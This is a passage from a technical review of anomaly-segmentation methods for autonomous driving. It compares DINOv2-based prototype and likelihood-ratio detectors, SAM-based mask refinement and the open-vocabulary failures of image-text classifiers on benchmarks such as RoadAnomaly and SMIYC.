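| Encoder | Type | Class outputs | Distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 28.6 | 27.8 | 33.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 40.0 | 40.9 | 46.7 |
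| MiT-B2 | Transformer | 69.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 56.4 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

All four were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to segment Cityscapes, so broader data cannot explain the gap. Better segmentation doesn't explain it either, because ConvNeXt-T segments Cityscapes more accurately than ViT-S. Galesso and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the transformers' attention heads, which split each feature vector into groups and compute them separately. When they retrained ViT-S with one head instead of six, AP fell from 80 to 45.

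cDNP's best results therefore come from features adapted to driving. To test general features, Galesso and colleagues also took a larger transformer, ViT-B, straight from DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, with no segmentation training. Distance alone gave an AP of 67.83 and an FPR95 of 18.99. The same architecture trained on Cityscapes reached 85.83 and 8.26. General features thus separated the anomalies much better than the convolutional networks did, even though those had learned the driving classes, but training on street scenes still helped a great deal.

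Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, went further and used frozen DINOv2 features with no training on driving scenes at all. Their method, PROWL, takes between 5 and 20 labelled examples of each known class from Cityscapes. It averages the features inside each example's outline, which gives one prototype per example. The similarity of a patch to the known classes is its highest cosine similarity to any prototype:

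v(x) = max over all prototypes p of cos(z(x), p)

Here z(x) is the patch's feature vector. PROWL rescales v to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the result from 1, and flags everything above a threshold of 0.55.

PROWL alone had an AP of 45.98 on images from the SMIYC anomaly track and 11.10 on images from the obstacle track. The scores rose to 75.25 and 73.53 when Sinhamahapatra and colleagues added CutLER, a network that outlines objects without classifying them. With CutLER, PROWL flags a whole object if most of its pixels look unknown.

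These figures are hard to compare with those of other detectors. SMIYC has public labels only for its validation images, and the anomaly track has ten of those. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues compare their results with scores that other researchers measured on the older RoadAnomaly set. When their detector doesn't reach 95% recall, they report the false positive rate at the highest recall it does reach, so the rate of 1.75 on the anomaly images may look better than a true FPR95 would.

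A test on railway scenes is more informative. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues gave PROWL six known classes, such as fence, platform and person, and it flagged vegetation and buildings as well as the pasted-in anomalies. The overlap with the true anomalies was 8.01% without object outlines and 83.29% with them. So a prototype detector also depends on a list, but of pictures instead of words. A detector with a query list may miss a caravan if "caravan" isn't on the list, while a prototype detector flags trees as anomalies if it has no prototype for vegetation.

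### A decision model for each class

PROWL's prototypes average the parts of an object together. A car's wheel and windshield look nothing alike, and their average resembles neither. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024) make this point in *PixOOD* about describing a class by a single mean. Their method instead uses a clustering algorithm to condense the training patches of each class into up to 1,000 patch prototypes.

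PixOOD also uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone. For each patch and each known class c, it computes two numbers:

z_c = (f_c, d_c)

The first, f_c, is the output for class c of a small network trained on Cityscapes labels. The second, d_c, is the distance from the patch to the nearest prototype of that class. A typical road patch has a high f_c and a small d_c for "road". With only two numbers per class, PixOOD can estimate a probability density from far fewer examples than it would need for DINOv2's 1,024 dimensions.

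PixOOD then fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to the values of z_c for the training patches of class c. It also assumes a second, very wide Gaussian for unknown objects, and divides one density by the other:

r(z_c) = p(z_c | known) / p(z_c | unknown)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio gives the fewest missed anomalies for any given rate of false alarms. This holds only if both densities are correct, and the one for unknown objects is a guess. That density is a Gaussian so wide that it probably varies little between patches, so the ratio mostly reflects how typical a patch is of the known class.

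The last step makes the classes comparable. F_c(r) is the share of training patches of class c whose ratio is no higher than r. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, who made the method fast enough for use on board a vehicle, write the final score as:

s(x) = 1 − max over c of F_c(r(z_c(x)))

If a patch of worn asphalt fits "road" best, and 3% of the road patches in the training data have a ratio as low or lower, its score is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. If the same share for a cow's best class is 0.01%, the cow's score is 0.9999. A threshold of 0.97 would wrongly flag about 3% of the training patches of each class, which makes the score much easier to interpret than most anomaly scores.

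In a journal version of the paper, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) add a single model for all classes. It uses the highest of the 19 class outputs and the distance to the nearest prototype of any class. They recommend the separate models when only one class matters, such as the road in obstacle detection, and the single model when the whole scene matters. The single model accounts for how common each class is, which suits benchmarks that pool all pixels.

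Vojíř and colleagues never train PixOOD on outliers. They argue that pasting in objects from a dataset such as COCO assumes what anomalies look like, which contradicts the meaning of the word "anomaly". The objection is fair, but rare normal surfaces remain a problem without such examples.

### Likelihood ratios with a learned outlier model

A density model of the known classes measures how common a feature is, and a rare feature need not belong to an unknown object. A second model, trained on examples of unknown objects, can help to tell the two apart. The following numbers are invented:

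| Patch | Density, known model | Density, outlier model | Outlier ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asphalt | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Wet cobblestones | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| Cow | 0.004 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Home-made farm machine | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

A detector that uses only the first column cannot flag the cow without also flagging the cobblestones, because the cobblestones have the lower density. A detector that uses the ratio can flag the cow alone. The cobblestones have low density under both models, so their ratio is below 1, while the cow's is 50.

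The farm machine in the last row resembles neither the known classes nor the outlier examples. With a threshold of 1, the ratio misses it, although the known density alone would have flagged it first. So how well a likelihood ratio works depends partly on whether the outlier examples resemble the objects that appear on the road.

In *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024) built such a detector on frozen DINOv2 features. They first trained a decoder and a classifier on Cityscapes and froze those too. Then they pasted objects from COCO into the street scenes and trained a small extra network, the unknown estimation module (UEM), to distinguish pasted pixels from ordinary ones. The module adds 788,000 parameters to a network of 101 million. Because the rest of the network stays frozen, its segmentation of known classes does not change,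 whereas retraining the network on outliers often makes it worse.

The anomaly score combines the module's two outputs with the original classifier:

LLR(x) = log p_out(x) − log p_in(x) − max over k of F_k(x)

The first two terms are the log of a ratio like the one in the table. The third subtracts the classifier's highest class output, so a patch that looks clearly like a road gets a lower score even if the module is unsure. The module can output actual densities, which UEM models with mixtures of Gaussians, or it can be a linear classifier. The linear version did better on both SMIYC tracks. Researchers can also compute such ratios for whole segments instead of pixels.

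Nayal, Shoeb and Güney measured each part separately, using DINOv2 features:

| Score | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known density alone | 64.77 | 28.25 | 15.00 | 40.70 |
| Outlier model alone | 88.54 | 13.55 | 63.53 | 3.76 |
| Ratio | 92.86 | 8.95 | 79.02 | 1.62 |

The ratio is best throughout, as the argument implies. But most of the improvement comes from the outlier model, which already gets within 5 points of the final AP on RoadAnomaly. This weakens the result as evidence for general features. Animals are common in both COCO and RoadAnomaly, so the outlier examples match that test unusually well. The backbone still matters, since scores drop when Nayal, Shoeb and Güney replace DINOv2 with a network pretrained on less varied data.

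### Allowing for poor outlier examples

Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address the mismatch between pasted objects and real ones. They do not estimate the two densities at all. Instead, they train a classifier to distinguish known from pasted patches and use its probabilities. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

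p_out(x) / p_in(x) = P(outlier | x) / P(known | x)

For example, if the classifier gives a patch an 80% probability of being an outlier, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Using a classifier avoids modelling densities in 1,024 dimensions, which is difficult.

Such classifiers tend to be overconfident about patches unlike anything in the training data. The classifier of Hölle and colleagues therefore outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, e_out and e_in, both of them positive. The score is:

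LR(x) = (e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1)

The added 1s have a large effect only when there is little evidence. Suppose a pasted zebra gets e_out = 99 and e_in = 1, while a strange object gets 0.5 and 0.01. Without the added 1s, the ratios would be 99 and 50, so the strange object would look almost as certain as the zebra. With them, the ratios are 50 and about 1.5. The strange object still ranks above an ordinary road patch, whose ratio is close to 0, so the method partly protects against the problem with the farm machine.

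Hölle and colleagues compared this classifier with an ordinary one on the same frozen DINOv2 features. The largest improvement was on a version of Lost and Found without objects from known classes, where AP rose from 73.67 to 80.90 and FPR95 fell from 6.63 to 1.20. The objects there include boxes and pallets, which differ a lot from those in COCO, so better handling of poor examples should help most on this dataset. On RoadAnomaly, where COCO is a better match, AP rose by less than 2 points.

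Hölle and colleagues also trained a detector on each of layers 1, 6, 12, 16, 21 and 24 of the 24-layer version of DINOv2. Layers 16 and 21 worked best, and their final detector uses layer 21. They explain that the early layers lack information about what a patch shows, while the last layer is less informative for this task.

The comparison used only the small validation set of the SMIYC anomaly track, so the exact order of the layers may not be reliable. But Galesso and colleagues had found something similar in other networks. The third of four stages worked best in both of their convolutional encoders. In ViT-B, the last layer's output gave an AP of 71.6, while the keys inside that layer, the vectors that attention uses to compare patches, gave 85.4. Testing only a backbone's final output could therefore underestimate how well it separates unknown objects.

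### Scores with and without outlier examples

The table lists the AP and FPR95 of the four detectors with comparable results:

| Detector | Outlier supervision | RoadAnomaly | SMIYC anomaly track | SMIYC obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDNP, ViT-B | No | 85.6 / 9.8 | 88.9 / 11.4 | 72.7 / 1.4 |
| PixOOD | No | 96.4 / 4.3 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| UEM, linear version | Yes | 90.9 / 8.0 | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
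| Hölle and colleagues | Yes | 93.0 / 4.8 | 94.2 / 5.8 | 91.1 / 0.2 |

PixOOD's RoadAnomaly result is the best evidence for this case. PixOOD uses a frozen backbone, no text and no outlier examples, yet it beats both detectors that train on outliers and has a higher AP than VL4AD's 88.9. Cows, boulders and traffic cones evidently lie apart from the known classes in DINOv2's feature space.

On the anomaly track, however, PixOOD's AP is more than 25 points below UEM's, and at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels, it also flags over half of the normal ones. The contrast is surprising because both sets consist of web images with similar kinds of object. VL4AD had the same pattern, mainly because it misclassified caravans as trucks. Caravans also look like trucks, so their visual features may be close to those of trucks, and PixOOD could be failing on the same images. Confirming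 this would require scores for each type of object.

If so, the problem is not inherent in visual features, because cDNP reaches an FPR95 of 11.4 on the anomaly track without using outlier examples. Its encoder was trained to distinguish the Cityscapes classes, whereas PixOOD keeps DINOv2's weights frozen. That training may help cDNP separate trucks and buses from unknown objects. But the two methods also score their features differently, so it is uncertain whether the encoder explains the difference in results.

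Outlier supervision gives more consistent results. UEM and the detector of Hölle and colleagues score above 90 on all three sets, with an FPR95 below 9. Hölle and colleagues report the lowest average false positive rate of the detectors they compared, 2.5% over five test sets, although many of the others had results for only some of them.

Tires are a problem for visual features too. Hölle and colleagues note that their detector marks tires and parts of trailers incompletely, because these also occur on known objects in Cityscapes. Their detector doesn't use text, so although VL4AD, which does, also did very badly on tires, a missing or misleading word is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A patch of a loose tire on the road looks much like a patch of a tire on a car. To tell them apart, a detector has to consider what surrounds the tire, but both cDNP and PixOOD score each patch by its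 own feature vector. DINOv2's features include some context from neighbouring patches, but apparently not enough to distinguish the two.

### Why a training-free detector did so much worse

Good features do not guarantee a good detector. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (October 2025), Nayal, Salloum and colleagues tested InternImage, a large convolutional model already fine-tuned to segment Cityscapes, without training it further. The larger of two versions reached an AP of 50.02 and an FPR95 of 61.55 on RoadAnomaly. Their comparison table lists cDNP at 85.60 and 9.80, and OoDDINO at 95.21 and 2.11.

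The method groups each image's features into five clusters. It marks a pixel as uncertain if the segmentation network's highest class output for that pixel is below 1.5, and marks a whole cluster as unknown if more than 30% of its pixels are uncertain.

A street scene can easily contain more than five kinds of thing. Suppose a brown cow ends up in the same cluster as some dry vegetation and makes up a fifth of it. Even if the network is uncertain about every cow pixel, the cluster stays below the 30% threshold for uncertain pixels as long as the network is confident about the plants, and the detector misses the cow. In another image, the network might be uncertain about 35% of a cluster of buildings because the architecture is unfamiliar, and the detector would flag all of them.

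Nayal, Salloum and colleagues suspect that the false positives come from overlap between known and unknown features in complex scenes. The comparison with cDNP suggests another reason. Neither method trains on outliers, and both start from a network trained on Cityscapes. But cDNP compares every patch with 100,000 stored features of normal scenes, while the InternImage method compares patches only with others in the same image. Clustering can show that a region differs from its surroundings, but not whether such regions are normal on a road. To judge that, the method relies on the network's confidence, which is often misleading for unknown objects.

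The type of network may also matter. When Galesso and colleagues used ConvNeXt-T, another convolutional encoder with the same kind of decoder, class outputs alone gave an AP of 40.04 and an FPR95 of 59.43, not far from InternImage's results. Adding the distance to stored features raised AP only to 46.74, so a better scoring method might not help InternImage much either. Running cDNP's distance score on InternImage features would show how much the network and the scoring method each contribute, but Nayal, Salloum and colleagues do not report this test. On ADE-OoD, a benchmark of more general scenes, their method trailed cDNP by a smaller margin (48.77 AP against 62.35).

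*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) differs more fundamentally from both. It builds on Grounding DINO, a text-guided object detector that, despite its name, is not one of the self-supervised DINO backbones. Grounding DINO draws boxes around possible anomalies, while a frozen anomaly detector scores the pixels. Another network then sets one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for those outside. Liu and colleagues trained the added parts on synthetic images that contain outliers.

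OoDDINO's result of 95.21 and 2.11 uses RbA as the pixel detector. RbA, which also relies on outlier supervision, scored 85.42 and 6.92 by itself. OoDDINO therefore improved an already strong detector, whereas the InternImage method started with only a segmentation network. On the SMIYC anomaly track, adding OoDDINO to RbA cut FPR95 from 11.6 to 7.7 but also lowered AP from 90.9 to 85.6.

Liu and colleagues also measured what each part adds to RPL, a weaker pixel detector that also trains on outliers. On RoadAnomaly, RPL alone had an AP of 71.60. When they used Grounding DINO's boxes directly and treated everything outside them as normal, AP fell to 63.33, because the boxes missed some anomalies and included normal objects. AP was 76.60 with separate thresholds inside and outside the boxes, 85.11 when Grounding DINO instead received maps of where the segmentation network was uncertain, and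 87.13 with both additions.

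## The case that a class-agnostic segmenter can outline any object

The detector of Hölle and colleagues marks loose tires incompletely, because parts of a tire look like things on ordinary cars. Segment Anything (SAM) could fill in the rest. It has no classes, so no object can fall outside them. Kirillov and colleagues let annotators outline any kind of thing for its training data, which include shapeless regions as well as separate objects. A home-made farm machine should therefore be no harder for SAM to outline than a cow.

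SAM can usually outline an unusual object in a road image, at least roughly, once it is given a point on it. *UGainS* (Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, using the true labels to give SAM one point at the center of each anomalous object. The metric was instance AP, which counts objects instead of pixels. A predicted mask is correct if its overlap with a true object passes a threshold, and the score averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%. SAM reached an instance AP of 49.94, and 77.56 at the 50% threshold alone.

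### Why a mask needs a second signal

On a real road, nobody supplies point prompts to mark the unexpected object. Given a grid of points instead, SAM also outlines cars, lane markings and shadows. A street scene may yield a hundred masks, only one of which is a lost box. SAM estimates the quality of each mask, but that doesn't single out the box, because a sharp outline of a parked car should also score high.

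These estimates are poor anomaly scores, even in the test with perfect points. When Nekrasov and colleagues used them this way, pixel AP was only 8.39 although every point lay on an anomaly, presumably because some masks had spread to the surrounding road. When each mask instead got the average RbA score of its pixels, pixel AP rose to 70.46. But instance AP fell from 49.94 to 36.18, because RbA gave low scores to some objects that SAM had outlined well. The detector that scores the masks therefore limits the result even when SAM has all the right prompts.

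### Prompts from an anomaly map

UGainS replaces the perfect points with points from RbA's anomaly map. Like VL4AD, RbA computes its score from the mask values s_i(x) and class scores c_i(k) of a Mask2Former network:

U(x) = −Σ_k Σ_i s_i(x) · c_i(k)

VL4AD uses the highest class score at each pixel, while RbA adds up the scores of all 19 classes. Both give their highest anomaly scores to pixels that no mask covers.

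UGainS keeps the pixels above a threshold and picks 50 of them by farthest point sampling, which places each new point as far as possible from those already chosen. Of SAM's three masks per point, UGainS keeps the one with the best quality estimate. It scores each mask by its average RbA score, removes duplicates and adds the mask scores to the original map. SAM itself stays unchanged. The table gives AP and FPR95, with RbA as Nekrasov and colleagues re-implemented it:

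| Detector | Outlier supervision | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 74.8 / 17.8 | 59.5 / 11.3 |
| UGainS | No | 81.3 / 11.6 | 70.9 / 10.4 |
| RbA | Yes | 87.1 / 12.1 | 75.6 / 7.5 |
| UGainS | Yes | 89.0 / 10.4 | 80.1 / 6.6 |

SAM helps more when the first map is weaker, but it doesn't make up for the missing outlier training.

The main weakness is that some objects never get a point. On Lost and Found, the 50 points reached only 71.81% of the anomalous objects, and 64.70% of the points lay on something else. Adding points lowered instance AP from 30.82 with 20 points to 29.75 with 50 and 24.44 with 300, because the extra points mostly produced false objects. The masks alone had an FPR95 of 99.54, which fell to 6.61 when UGainS added RbA's map back in, evidently because the map contained useful scores for anomalous pixels that the masks had left out.

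Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (2024), prompt SAM with boxes instead of points. They argue that a single misplaced point can make SAM segment the wrong object, while a box tolerates noise in the anomaly map. Their method, S2M, starts with a map from an existing detector, usually RPL. Faster R-CNN, an object detector trained on Cityscapes images with pasted COCO objects, takes this map as input and draws boxes around likely anomalies. SAM then receives the photograph and the boxes, and S2M marks everything inside the resulting masks as anomalous.

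This removes the need to choose a threshold for the pixel scores. Zhao and colleagues compared S2M's masks with those from RPL and PEBAL, another detector that trains on outliers, and gave both the threshold that worked best on each test set. The figures are the overlap with the true anomalies, in percent:

| Test set | RPL | S2M with RPL's map | PEBAL | S2M with PEBAL's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
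| SMIYC anomaly track, validation | 68.8 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| SMIYC obstacle track, validation | 28.7 | 67.6 | 6.7 | 40.8 |
| RoadAnomaly | 51.0 | 58.5 | 33.8 | 36.2 |

The improvement is largest for small obstacles, where a few stray pixels on the road can outweigh the object. But the first detector matters far more than the segmenter. With the same segmenter, S2M scores 22 to 27 points lower using PEBAL's map than using RPL's, while changing SAM's size altered the overlap by less than one point on the two Fishyscapes sets.

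The exact gains are uncertain because the SMIYC validation sets have only 10 and 30 images. S2M adds 1% random noise to the anomaly maps during training. Zhao and colleagues chose that level based on its results on these test images. With 2% noise, the overlap would have been 83.4 on the anomaly track and 60.6 on the obstacle track.

S2M's pixel scores are also less impressive than its masks. On the obstacle track, FPR95 improved from 0.09 to 0.02, but AP fell from 96.91 to 91.73. S2M gives every pixel in a mask the confidence of the mask's box, so one misjudged box can give many pixels the wrong score.

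S2M cannot draw a box around an object that leaves no trace in the first anomaly map. Zhao and colleagues show two images with tiny, translucent obstacles where RPL's best overlap was 0.03% and 0.01%. SAM got no prompt for either obstacle, so it could not correct RPL's mistake.

### Scoring segments without an anomaly map

A system can avoid this dependence by first segmenting the whole image with SAM. In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024) prompt SAM with a regular grid of points, then discard poor masks, duplicates and masks outside the region of interest. For each remaining segment, they take a vector of 2,048 numbers from inside SAM's mask decoder.

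To judge the segment, they compare this vector with two reference sets, one of free road and one of obstacles, with 10,000 segments each. The idea is the same as in likelihood ratios for pixels, but the best version uses similarities instead of estimated densities:

ratio = average cosine similarity to the 5 nearest obstacle segments / average cosine similarity to the 5 nearest free-road segments

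The method reports an obstacle if the ratio is at least 1. If a lost box has average similarities of 0.8 to the obstacles and 0.6 to the road, its ratio is 1.33, so it is reported. A lane marking with similarities of 0.7 and 0.9 has a ratio of 0.78 and counts as free road. An object doesn't have to look much like any reference obstacle, as long as it looks even less like road.

In the next table, "overlap" is the average overlap with the true obstacles, "precision" is the average precision of the predicted segments, and F1 combines the two kinds of error:

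| Test set | Detector | Pixel AP | Overlap | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC obstacle track | Segment ratio | 92.0 | 62.9 | 81.9 | 78.4 |
| SMIYC obstacle track | UNO | 93.2 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 77.7 |
| SMIYC obstacle track | RbA | 95.1 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| Lost and Found | Segment ratio | 83.7 | 49.7 | 95.9 | 72.6 |
| Lost and Found | NFlowJS | 89.3 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.8 |

The segment method has the highest F1 on both sets because of its precision. UNO and NFlowJS, the methods closest to it in F1, cover the true obstacles better. Considering whole segments therefore removes many false alarms but does not find more of the obstacles.

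Shoeb and colleagues could not compute FPR95 on Lost and Found because SAM left more than 5% of the obstacles merged with the road, and these counted as free road at any threshold. One cause is the grid, since a small object can lie between its points. With SAM's default grid of 32 by 32, the points on an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels are 64 pixels apart horizontally and 32 pixels apart vertically. Placing extra points where another model is uncertain could help, but Shoeb and colleagues note that this would still miss objects that the other model takes for road.

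The reference segments may partly explain the good precision. They come from an internal dataset of real road obstacles, recorded with a test vehicle in cities and on highways. The detectors in the previous comparisons learned from pasted COCO objects, which resemble real obstacles much less.

### SAM 2 on video

SAM 2 extends the model to video and keeps a memory of earlier frames. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (September 2025), Rai, Karthik and colleagues built two detectors on SAM 2 and compared them with 11 other methods on up to four sets of driving videos. Three sets come from existing data (Lost and Found, SOS and LidarSOD). The fourth, AsRO, has 12,480 frames that they selected from the Chinese Apolloscape dataset, with objects such as traffic cones, tricycles and dustbins.

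The first detector, CC-SAM2, freezes SAM 2 and trains a new mask decoder on videos without anomalies. The decoder outputs one mask per known class. A pixel's anomaly score is its highest class output with the sign reversed, so pixels that fit no known class get the highest scores. The other detector, HM2F-Video, puts SAM 2's image encoder into Mask2Former-Video, an existing video segmentation network, and computes a similar score. Both detectors are trained on driving classes, so neither relies on class-agnostic masks to find the obstacles.

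The table lists AP and FPR95. The last column combines the best AP and the best FPR95 among the other methods, which may belong to different detectors:

| Videos | CC-SAM2 | HM2F-Video | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 57.8 / 6.2 | 54.0 / 53.6 | 60.5 / 22.8 |
| SOS | 79.2 / 3.7 | 53.9 / unclear | 86.2 / 7.7 |
| LidarSOD | 14.0 / 25.6 | 1.2 / 46.0 | 5.1 / 26.1 |
| AsRO | 2.1 / 3.9 | not reported | 0.7 / 21.7 |

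For HM2F-Video on SOS, the AP comes from a separate test, because the main comparison repeats its LidarSOD figures there, apparently by mistake.

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four sets, which makes it the best evidence that a SAM model can help with obstacles that are hard for other detectors. But its outlines are poor. On Lost and Found, its object-level F1 was 14.70, while EAM, which processes single images, reached 46.67. CC-SAM2's advantage seems to come from SAM 2's features, not from the clean masks SAM is known for. The detectors it was compared with may also have been weak. RbA had an FPR95 of 94.40 on these Lost and Found videos, although its published figure for the relabelled Fishyscapes version is 6.30.

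Rai and colleagues attribute the low false positive rates to the use of several frames, but their own test gives this only limited support. On SOS, CC-SAM2's AP fell from 65.29 with two input frames to 42.63 with four and 16.92 with eight, and they did not report a one-frame version. They suspect AP fell because the frames, about three per second, are too far apart to be closely related.

SAM 2's encoder does not help in every design. On Lost and Found, HM2F-Video, which uses this encoder, had a lower AP than the original Mask2Former-Video (54.0 against 60.5) and about twice the FPR95. On SOS, its AP was only 3.30 with a frozen encoder and 53.89 after fine-tuning. CC-SAM2 also keeps the encoder frozen and does much better, so the features contain the necessary information, but the decoder has to be able to use it.

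### Cleaner outlines or newly found objects

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, tested the effect of adding SAM to RbA separately from the effect of further training. Their method passes RbA's anomaly map to SAM as a mask prompt, along with the road's location, and fine-tunes SAM's decoder on Cityscapes images with pasted COCO objects.

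Using the map as a prompt without fine-tuning the decoder raised AP on RoadAnomaly only from 85.42 to 85.90 and lowered it on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 70.81 to 70.49. Fine-tuning the decoder with the same prompt raised AP to 92.31 and 72.98, and the full method reached 92.46 and 76.10. Most of the improvement on RoadAnomaly therefore came from training with example anomalies. UGainS did improve with an unchanged SAM, perhaps because SAM draws the outline itself when prompted with points, while a mask prompt already contains the map's errors.

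Zheng and colleagues' object-level scores also suggest cleaner predictions. On the obstacle track, the precision of the predicted segments rose from 58.80 to 66.80, while their overlap with the true obstacles hardly changed (58.40 and 58.49). On the anomaly track, where objects are larger, both scores improved.

The newest test comes from Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*. They used SAM 3, which *SAM 3* (2025) introduced as a model that also accepts words as prompts, but for this step they prompted it only with a grid of points. Each mask n gets the average anomaly score s_n of its pixels. Where masks overlap, a pixel's new score is a weighted average:

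S(x) = Σ_n s_n · M_n(x) / Σ_n M_n(x)

M_n(x) is the probability that pixel x belongs to mask n. Delić and colleagues applied this to three detectors, including their own, SAFe, which models the density of frozen DINOv3 features. The figures are AP and FPR95:

| Detector | RoadAnomaly, before | RoadAnomaly, after | Lost and Found, before | Lost and Found, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 88.5 / 7.4 | 88.1 / 9.1 | 81.8 / 1.3 | 88.7 / 2.7 |
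| PixOOD | 66.4 / 27.9 | 72.3 / 25.1 | 40.6 / 8.9 | 66.5 / 13.0 |
| SAFe | 89.7 / 7.6 | 92.7 / 7.7 | 60.4 / 2.5 | 77.2 / 6.7 |

Before averaging, PixOOD's AP on RoadAnomaly is 30 points below the 96.4 reported elsewhere. The change from averaging is still informative, but the gap casts doubt on the 96.4 result, which was the best single result for frozen visual features.

On Lost and Found, AP improved but FPR95 got worse for all three detectors. If SAM 3 were recovering objects the detectors had missed, FPR95 should have improved, because it depends on the anomalous pixels that are hardest to find. UGainS showed a similar pattern on the same dataset, where AP improved for all five anomaly maps and FPR95 got worse for all but RbA's.

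Averaging anomaly scores over each mask can improve or worsen detection. Suppose a box covers 400 pixels, of which 100 have an anomaly score of 0.9 and 300 have 0.2. The average is 0.375, so a threshold of 0.3 detects the whole box instead of a quarter of it. If a shadow had the same scores, averaging would make the false alarm four times as large. And if SAM merges the box with 39,600 pixels of road that score 0.05, the average is below 0.06 and the box goes undetected, even if all its pixels had scored 0.9.

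SAM therefore mainly completes objects that another detector has already partly found. The main evidence that it may do more comes from Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, who labelled the individual objects in Fishyscapes Lost and Found and both SMIYC tracks. They compared UGainS with Mask2Anomaly, which groups neighbouring anomalous pixels without using SAM, and measured instance AP by object size:

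| Object size | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 pixels | 8.50 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.43 | 30.29 |
| Over 10,000 pixels | 17.41 | 32.19 |

UGainS is much better on small objects, even when a 50% overlap counts as a match (19.94 against 2.68), so more precise edges don't fully explain the difference. But the two methods start from different anomaly maps, and RbA may have marked more of the small objects. UGainS does worse on large objects, possibly because SAM returns parts, such as the head of a cow, as separate objects. Nekrasov and colleagues also found that UGainS produced too many false objects and, although it was the best of the three methods they tested, missed most of the anomalies when it had to draw boxes around them.

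SAFe later raised instance AP from UGainS's 27.2 to 41.7 on the obstacle track, and from 27.1 to 32.6 on Lost and Found, using SAM 3's masks and a further step that uses word prompts. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation GPU, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 100 meters. SAM 3 accounts for about three quarters of that time. S2M, with the smallest version of SAM, took 0.276 seconds per image, 0.059 seconds more than RPL alone.

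## The case that the unknown object returns through the list of words

SAM needs another model to decide which of its outlines are anomalies. An image-text model can decide this from words alone, but somebody has to choose the words before the car sets off. Miller and colleagues argue that this brings back the unknown-object problem, because the model labels an object whose word is not on the list with the most similar word that is.

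The argument accepts that broad pretraining produces good features. The weak step comes afterwards, when the model turns similarities into a label. For an image vector e and word vectors t₁ to t_N, that step is:

label = the word k with the largest cos(e, t_k)

One of the N similarities is always the largest, however small it is, and a softmax can make the choice look certain. The following similarities for a picture of a caravan are invented, and the temperature is 0.01:

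| Word | Similarity | Probability with three words | Probability with "caravan" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.27 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| car | 0.22 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| person | 0.12 | about 0% | about 0% |
| caravan | 0.30 | not on the list | 95.2% |

The image, the model and the similarity to "truck" are the same in both cases. VL4AD's anomaly score is the negative of the highest probability among the known words, so the caravan would score about −0.99 (clearly normal) without the extra word and −0.05 (clearly anomalous) with it.

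An added word helps only if it fits the object about as well as the wrong known class does, or better, but it doesn't have to be exactly right. If the list contained "trailer" with a similarity of 0.28 instead of "caravan", the probability of "truck" would still fall to 27%. An unrelated word with a similarity of 0.15 would leave it at 99%.

### Removing the right answer

To measure how often this happens, Miller and colleagues tested every image twice. In the first test, the query list contained all the dataset's classes, and they kept only the correct answers. In the second, they removed the image's true class from the list, so any answer had to be wrong. A safe system would be much less confident in the second test, and a confidence threshold would separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

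They ran six image-text classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 classes. Recall is the share of correct answers that the threshold keeps, and precision is the share of correct answers among everything it keeps. The table uses whichever confidence score worked best for each model:

| Classifier | Accuracy with the full list | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 46.2% |
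| CoCa | 63.4% | 46.8% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 48.1% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 52.1% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 58.4% |

About half of the answers that pass the threshold are therefore wrong. When the threshold was strict enough for 95% precision, no classifier kept more than 11.1% of the correct answers.

These precision figures depend on how many unknown images the test contains. Even without a threshold, CLIP would have a precision of 38%, because it gave 31,023 correct answers in the first test and 50,000 wrong ones in the second. On a real road, unknown objects are much rarer, so precision would be higher. The share of unknown images wrongly accepted as known does not depend on how many there are, and the published figures imply that it is about 69% for CLIP and 53% for LanguageBind.

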